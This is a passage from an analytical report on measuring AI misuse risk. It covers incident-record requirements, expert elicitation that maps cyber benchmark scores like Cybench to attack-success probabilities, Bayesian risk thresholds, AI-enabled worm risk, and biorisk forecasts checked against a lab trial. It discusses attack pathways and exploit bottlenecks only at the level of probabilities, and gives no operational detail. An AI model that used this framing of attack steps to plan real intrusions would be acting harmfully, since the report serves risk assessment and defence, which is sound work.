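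METR first asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the reason, and then guessed how much of the change was due to AI. Google DeepMind instead asked whether AI had sped up the whole research process, and attributed its latest gain to other causes. We can't use the share of code that AI writes to decide between them, because AI could write nearly all of the code without speeding anything up if checking it takes as long as writing it used to.

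The two companies may also actually differ, or Google DeepMind may have changed since October. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. A fair comparison would use the same index, baseline period and adjustment for computing power at both companies, with an outside assessor for both. It still wouldn't yield a useful correlation between test scores and research speed, because two companies provide only two data points, and a straight line fits any two points.

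### What an incident record would need to contain

CSIS recommends that evaluations record the harmful outcome in question, the attacker's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model weakens and the obstacles that remain. It also calls for incident reports and audit logs. If incident reports used the same headings as the tests, researchers could match them up. To calculate a category's predictive validity, they would need at least these entries:

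| Entry | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, tools, computing budget and safeguards | A score applies to one set-up, and the same model may do much better or worse in another |
| Test scores from before the event | Testers who know about the event may choose or mark tests differently |
| Number of attempts, including failures | Without it, heavily used models look more dangerous |
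| The user's skill and resources | An expert's success may owe little to the model |
| The target's defences | A weak model can succeed against a weak target |
| Severity, judged by someone who hasn't seen the scores | Models and their makers may exaggerate or play down a result |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure | Microsoft, for example, dates flaws by when it fixes and discloses them |
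| An estimate of what would have happened without the model | The attacker might have succeeded anyway |

The number of attempts is probably the hardest figure to get, and it can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose people use one model in 2,000 attempted attacks and succeed 40 times, and use another in 200 attempts and succeed 20 times. The first model has twice as many incidents, but its success rate is 2%, compared with 10% for the second. Companies could estimate attempts from their logs for models they run themselves, but a model that anyone can download has no central log.

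Incidents are becoming easier to reconstruct in detail. Hugging Face used AI to piece together more than 17,000 logged events from the July breach, and CSIS reports that this took hours instead of days. Companies would also have to record the small incidents and near misses that they now have little reason to publish.

The record would also have to cover at least 16 independent models, each with its own attempts and outcomes, for an observed correlation of 0.5 between scores and outcomes to have a 95% interval entirely above zero. To justify a separate cyber category, researchers would also need those models' general scores and their outcomes in another field, such as AI research. A cyber score that predicted research speed and break-ins equally well would probably be measuring general ability.

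## Expert estimates: turning test scores into probabilities of harm

Incident records contain too little data to show how much harm follows from a given test score, but companies still have to make decisions about new models. Risk modellers therefore try to estimate the harm using expert judgment. They split a threat pathway into steps, assign each step a probability of success, and ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would change that probability. They then multiply the probabilities and account for the number of attacks and the damage each does. This produces a numerical estimate of harm rather than a rating such as "High".

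### Why one hard step can outweigh the rest

Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed. Four succeed with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. The table shows what happens if AI improves one step.

| Change | Average over the five steps | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.066 |
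| An easy step rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.073 |
| The hard step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| The hard step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.76 in both middle rows, but the attack becomes 11% more likely to succeed in one and twice as likely in the other. In the last row it becomes five times as likely, yet the average rises only from 0.74 to 0.82. A developer who averaged the steps into one cyber score would see little difference between an improvement that raises the risk slightly and one that raises it a lot.

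Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, the effect of a change in one step depends on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Modellers can use logarithms to divide an increase in risk among the steps, with each step contributing ln(new probability / old probability). If AI raised an easy step from 0.9 to 1.0 and the hard step from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack would become 5.6 times as likely to succeed, and the hard step would account for 94% of the increase on this logarithmic scale.

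### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one is estimated assuming the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. If experts judge each step by itself, multiplying their answers assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. That is rarely true, because a skilled attacker or a strong model tends to do well at many steps.

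The error can be very large in a long attack. If ten independent steps each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If instead the same half of attackers succeed at every step, half of the attacks succeed. In the five-step example, the separate probabilities alone are consistent with any overall chance from 0 to 0.10. The upper limit is 0.10 because the attack can't succeed more often than its hardest step.

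*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as a tool for this problem. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. Someone still has to estimate that degree, and there is little data on it for attacks that use AI.

### The Cybench workshop

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each labelled with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used it to estimate the chance of success at one step of an attack. In a two-hour online workshop, they asked experts to imagine a cybercrime group that has already got into a large company by phishing. The experts were asked how likely the group is to create working malware if it has an AI model and a given puzzle is the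 hardest that model can solve. The organisers gave them professional forecasters' estimate of 25% for the same group without AI.

The organisers invited 20 specialists in AI and cyber security. Eleven accepted and seven stayed to the end, but they later discarded answers from two who had misread the question. On average, the experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

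The averages hide a split between the two discussion groups. These are the final answers of the five experts with published estimates for all five puzzles:

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
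| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that solving isolated puzzles is different from developing real malware, which involves many messy, connected problems. If the other steps of the attack stay the same, Group A's estimate for the hardest puzzle implies that the whole attack becomes about 2.9 times as likely to succeed, and Group B's implies about 1.5 times.

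The five final estimates may reflect only two independent opinions, one from each group, because participants saw and discussed their own group's estimates before giving a final figure. On the four-hour puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, close to the other two members. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a puzzle's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. The organisers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, so shared employers don't explain the split between the groups. The order of the puzzles may also have pushed estimates up, since some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle.

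Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement. It is about how well puzzle scores predict real operations (their predictive validity). They recommend tests closer to the real task, including trials that measure uplift directly.

### Nine models of cyber attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method in December 2025 from one step to nine complete scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Expected yearly damage in each scenario is

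number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and kept only those where failure would make the whole attack fail. Experts estimated each step's probability assuming the attacker had completed the previous one, which accounts for dependence between steps as long as nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. If an attacker can try either of two independent methods for a step, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, methods that work 30% and 40% of the time give a 58% chance of completing the step.

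The team reviewed more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose two. They generally linked a factor to Cybench if it involved cryptography or creative use of tools, and to BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, if it involved exploiting systems in everyday use. This is at least a start on giving different steps different scores.

Nine of the 43 experts the team approached made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert could have had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To save time, the team skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This is reasonable because perfecting such a step would make the attack at most 18% more likely to succeed.

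For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. However, its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's. The eight scenarios without human estimates are therefore much weaker evidence.

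The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and this removed the highest damage values and lowered the average.

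The causes of the increase differed between scenarios. Better AI sometimes increased the number of attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed, and the most important steps in an attack also varied. A ranking of cyber skills by danger that is accurate for one kind of attack would therefore be misleading for another. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

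### Testing the bottleneck directly

Modellers can avoid much of the guesswork about puzzles by picking one bottleneck and asking what would happen if AI removed it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. In the paper, the bottleneck is the "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, gains extensive control of the machine and spreads without anyone clicking on anything.

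When cyber experts and skilled forecasters in a small pilot survey assumed this ability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The report concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build such exploits, the extra damage from data-destroying worms could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

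Here testers can look directly for the capability in the risk model, so experts no longer have to guess what a puzzle score implies about it. They still have to guess how many attackers would use it and how much damage would follow. Like any bottleneck test, this one gives no warning about attacks that bypass the bottleneck.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Company thresholds are mostly yes-or-no judgments about whether a model has a dangerous capability. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that such thresholds can't express how likely each outcome is, and that words like "meaningful" leave room for self-serving interpretations. They propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, the kind of model also used for the nine cyber scenarios.

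A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes influence others. Each node has a set of possible states and a probability for each state. When someone enters new evidence about one node, the software recalculates the probabilities for the others.

Suppose experts put the chance that a model can build a certain kind of exploit at 20%. A model with this ability would pass a particular test 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of the ability rises to

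0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

If the model passes a second, equally informative test, the probability rises to 0.69, provided the two results are independent once we know whether the model has the ability. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, the probability should stay close to 0.43. AI benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, so a network that counts each one as independent evidence will produce probabilities that are far too extreme.

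Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, using variables such as how realistic the messages are, how well they target people and how far AI automates the campaign. They draw on an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated phishing messages. The rate was about the same for human experts' messages and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The 54% figure could inform one node, but others would have to cover what happens after the click.

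They also suggest ways to validate a network. One is to check whether its output agrees with red-teaming results, though agreement would prove little if the same results had been used to build the network. A better check is whether the network would have predicted later attacks, given only what people knew beforehand. Even an accurate network can't determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question.

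### One benchmark for many skills

Two hacking benchmarks are arguably a poor basis for estimating everything an attacker does. Neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the nine models used them for steps that depend on it. Murray and colleagues accept this, but explain that they tied each factor to a single benchmark because combining benchmarks would require too many estimates. With five levels of difficulty per benchmark, one benchmark requires five estimates per factor, two require 25 and three require 125.

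They suggest adding hidden variables for underlying abilities, or working out which combinations of scores are likely to raise the risk and asking experts only about those. With the second option, the questions should cover uneven profiles, such as a high score on one benchmark and a low score on another. Few models have such profiles, because benchmarks correlate strongly, but separate scores are meant to identify those few.

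Ranking tasks by difficulty required the experts to assume that a model able to solve one puzzle could also solve all the easier ones. But AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Several workshop participants noticed that human solving time reflects how tedious a task is as well as the skill it requires.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

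The nine models hold defences fixed and estimate each factor separately, but the factors affect one another. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits attract twice as many attackers, damage quadruples. But if defenders respond by strengthening their defences against the step that AI made easy, damage may hardly rise.

Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that later versions of their models can include defences. This reply is reasonable for a short-term estimate but weak for a forecast several years ahead. They also expect to revise the models as criminals change their methods.

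This method works worst for the scenarios that worry developers most, in which AI makes possible an attack that nobody attempts today. For example, amateur hackers don't currently attack uranium-processing plants, so the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Modellers would have to estimate the number of attacks with no past attempts to base it on.

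### Experts with no outcomes to learn from

Experts on AI catastrophes can't check their estimates against outcomes, as weather forecasters can the next day, so nobody can tell whose estimates deserve the most weight. Modellers reply that explicit numbers at least let people find the exact step on which they disagree, and that nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgment. But nuclear regulators have drawn on that judgment on a much larger scale. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the US risk assessment of five nuclear plants published in 1990 involved several hundred experts over several years.

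Lorenz and Fritz propose checking indirectly whether an estimator is good: it should at least predict similar quantities that people can measure, and change its answers when it gets relevant evidence. They had panels of simulated experts predict the success rates of AI agents on three cyber benchmarks, hiding one result at a time. For the two leading models they tried, predictions correlated with actual results at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panels' stated ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all those the panel had seen, which is always the situation when forecasting the next frontier model. The check also compares benchmark scores only with other benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the panels can estimate harm accurately.

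When simulated panels repeated the ransomware study, their answers differed systematically from the human experts' answers. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the experts should assume, and a clearer version of the question produced consistent estimates.

### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

In biology, at least one step in expert judgment can be checked directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in their own specialities. Yet the trial found no clear benefit when novices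 used models of that generation in the laboratory.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict that trial's results. The group included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, as well as virologists and biosecurity experts.

| Median prediction of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Difference |
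|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists, who know the work best, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Superforecasters came much closer, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage was mostly in predicting how novices would do without AI. The gain they predicted from AI was almost as large as the virologists' in percentage points, and larger as a ratio (2 versus 1.3). A risk model requires an estimate of how much AI adds, and the trial gives no clear reason to prefer either group's estimate.

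Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but some of this may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Before the trial, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the people who predicted the trial best disagreed almost as widely about the risk of an outbreak.

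Parry and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. In the other survey, it had risen to 1.5% when experts assumed a set of AI capabilities that included a written test score, even though a laboratory result is closer to the harm than a test score is. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, and the 1.5% also depended on the other capabilities. Even so, anyone who wants to use such estimates should ask the same experts about both kinds of evidence.

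Nobody seems to have checked the cyber models' estimates in this way. RAND's trial recorded how people with AI did on separate parts of an attack, but the participants worked on practice targets, while the workshop's experts had imagined a criminal group inside a large company. To check the estimates fairly, modellers would need to ask experts about a trial's own steps before the results come out, as Parry and colleagues did in biology.
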